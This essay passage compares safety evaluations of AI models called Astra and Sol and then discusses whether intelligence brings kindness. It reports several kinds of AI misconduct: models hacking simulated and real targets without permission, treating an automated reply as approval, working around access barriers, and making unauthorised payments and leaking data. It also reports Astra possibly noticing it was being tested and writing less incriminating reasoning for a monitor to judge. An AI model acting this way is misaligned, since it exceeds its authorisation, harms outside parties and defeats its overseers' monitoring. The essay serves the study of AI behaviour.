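Suppose that both Astra and Sol tried in 35% of runs, but Astra succeeded in 83% of its attempts and Sol in 18%. They would be equally willing to attack, but would complete attacks in about 29% and 6% of runs, close to the actual figures. These attempt rates are invented, but Astra really is more skilled. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later test in which models had to take over a well-protected simulated company network. Astra succeeded in every completed run (11, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*), and Sol never succeeded. A set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and no human defenders tried to stop them.

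AISI also reported that Astra engaged in various kinds of attack activity more often than the older models, which suggests that it may have attempted attacks more often too. But the increase could also come from greater skill, because a more skilled model can get further into an attack and so has more chances to do something wrong.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which skill doesn't explain. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Astra therefore seems to have recognised that it needed authorisation, which is better than not asking, but it sometimes went ahead with very little justification.

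OpenAI's own tests suggest the opposite. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes giving models extremely hard hacking problems and placing an easier, forbidden target nearby. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of cases, while Astra never did. In another test, when models met a barrier such as a message denying them access, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

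OpenAI also tested models on ordinary office work and counted outcomes such as unauthorised payments and data leaks. The table shows these results alongside a rough measure of ability, each model's score on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical work. The last column gives the rate of these outcomes when the model also received a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation.

| Model | HealthBench Professional score | Harmful or unauthorised outcomes | With the written policy |
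|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7 | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57.7 | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The three GPT-5.6 models show no steady trend. The rate falls as ability rises from Luna to Terra, then goes back up with Sol. Astra's rate is much lower, but OpenAI had also changed how it trained the model to behave, so the improvement may have little to do with ability. The simplest demonstration that conduct can vary while ability stays the same is in the last column, where a page of instructions more than halved Sol's rate.

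OpenAI has an interest in its model looking safe, and it warns that a rate of zero in one test doesn't show that Astra would stay within every limit in other situations. It designed the test with the forbidden target after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. It says it didn't train Astra on that kind of test, though it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. AISI's simulation gave Astra a different opportunity to misbehave, and it did so fairly often. Both sets of results can be right, because a model can learn to behave well in the situations its developers anticipated and still misbehave in others.

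The institute's other work is similarly mixed. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed case. But during a routine comparison of two simulated networks, using seven models and 122 runs, AISI discovered that agents had acted without permission against real people and organisations. It later investigated why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had attempted a supply-chain attack, so the problem isn't confined to OpenAI's models.

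### From language models to a superintelligence

Zero Powers and Yudkowsky argued about a mind not shaped by human feelings. Language models are a poor test of that case because they learn from human writing. A superintelligence built another way might share none of the attitudes that language models pick up from that writing. Tests of language models therefore cover a small part of the range of minds that the orthogonality thesis is about, and Yudkowsky's old warning against anthropomorphism still applies to the rest.

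Developers also train these models to behave well, so the good conduct of a capable commercial model is better evidence that training can work than that intelligence makes it unnecessary. A test of whether intelligence brings kindness by itself would need to compare models of different ability that had never had such training. Even then, the text they learned from would include a great deal of human moral advice.

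Most of the tests also measure obedience, which is different from kindness. A model that stays within its authorised scope might have no concern for anyone, and would do harm if its authorised task were harmful. A model that cared about people might break a rule to help them. Molloy hoped for machines that wanted to be friendly, and we can't learn whether a machine wants that by counting unauthorised payments.

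A more capable model may also be harder to test. AISI said the main limitation of its result was that Astra might have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and less likely to include incriminating information there. This weakens one of OpenAI's favourable results. When OpenAI simulated Astra doing its employees' coding work, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour by having the written reasoning judged, so some of the improvement could come from Astra writing down less of what it was doing. OpenAI's other tests look at actions, which avoids this problem as long as the model can't tell that it is being watched, though a superintelligence probably could tell.
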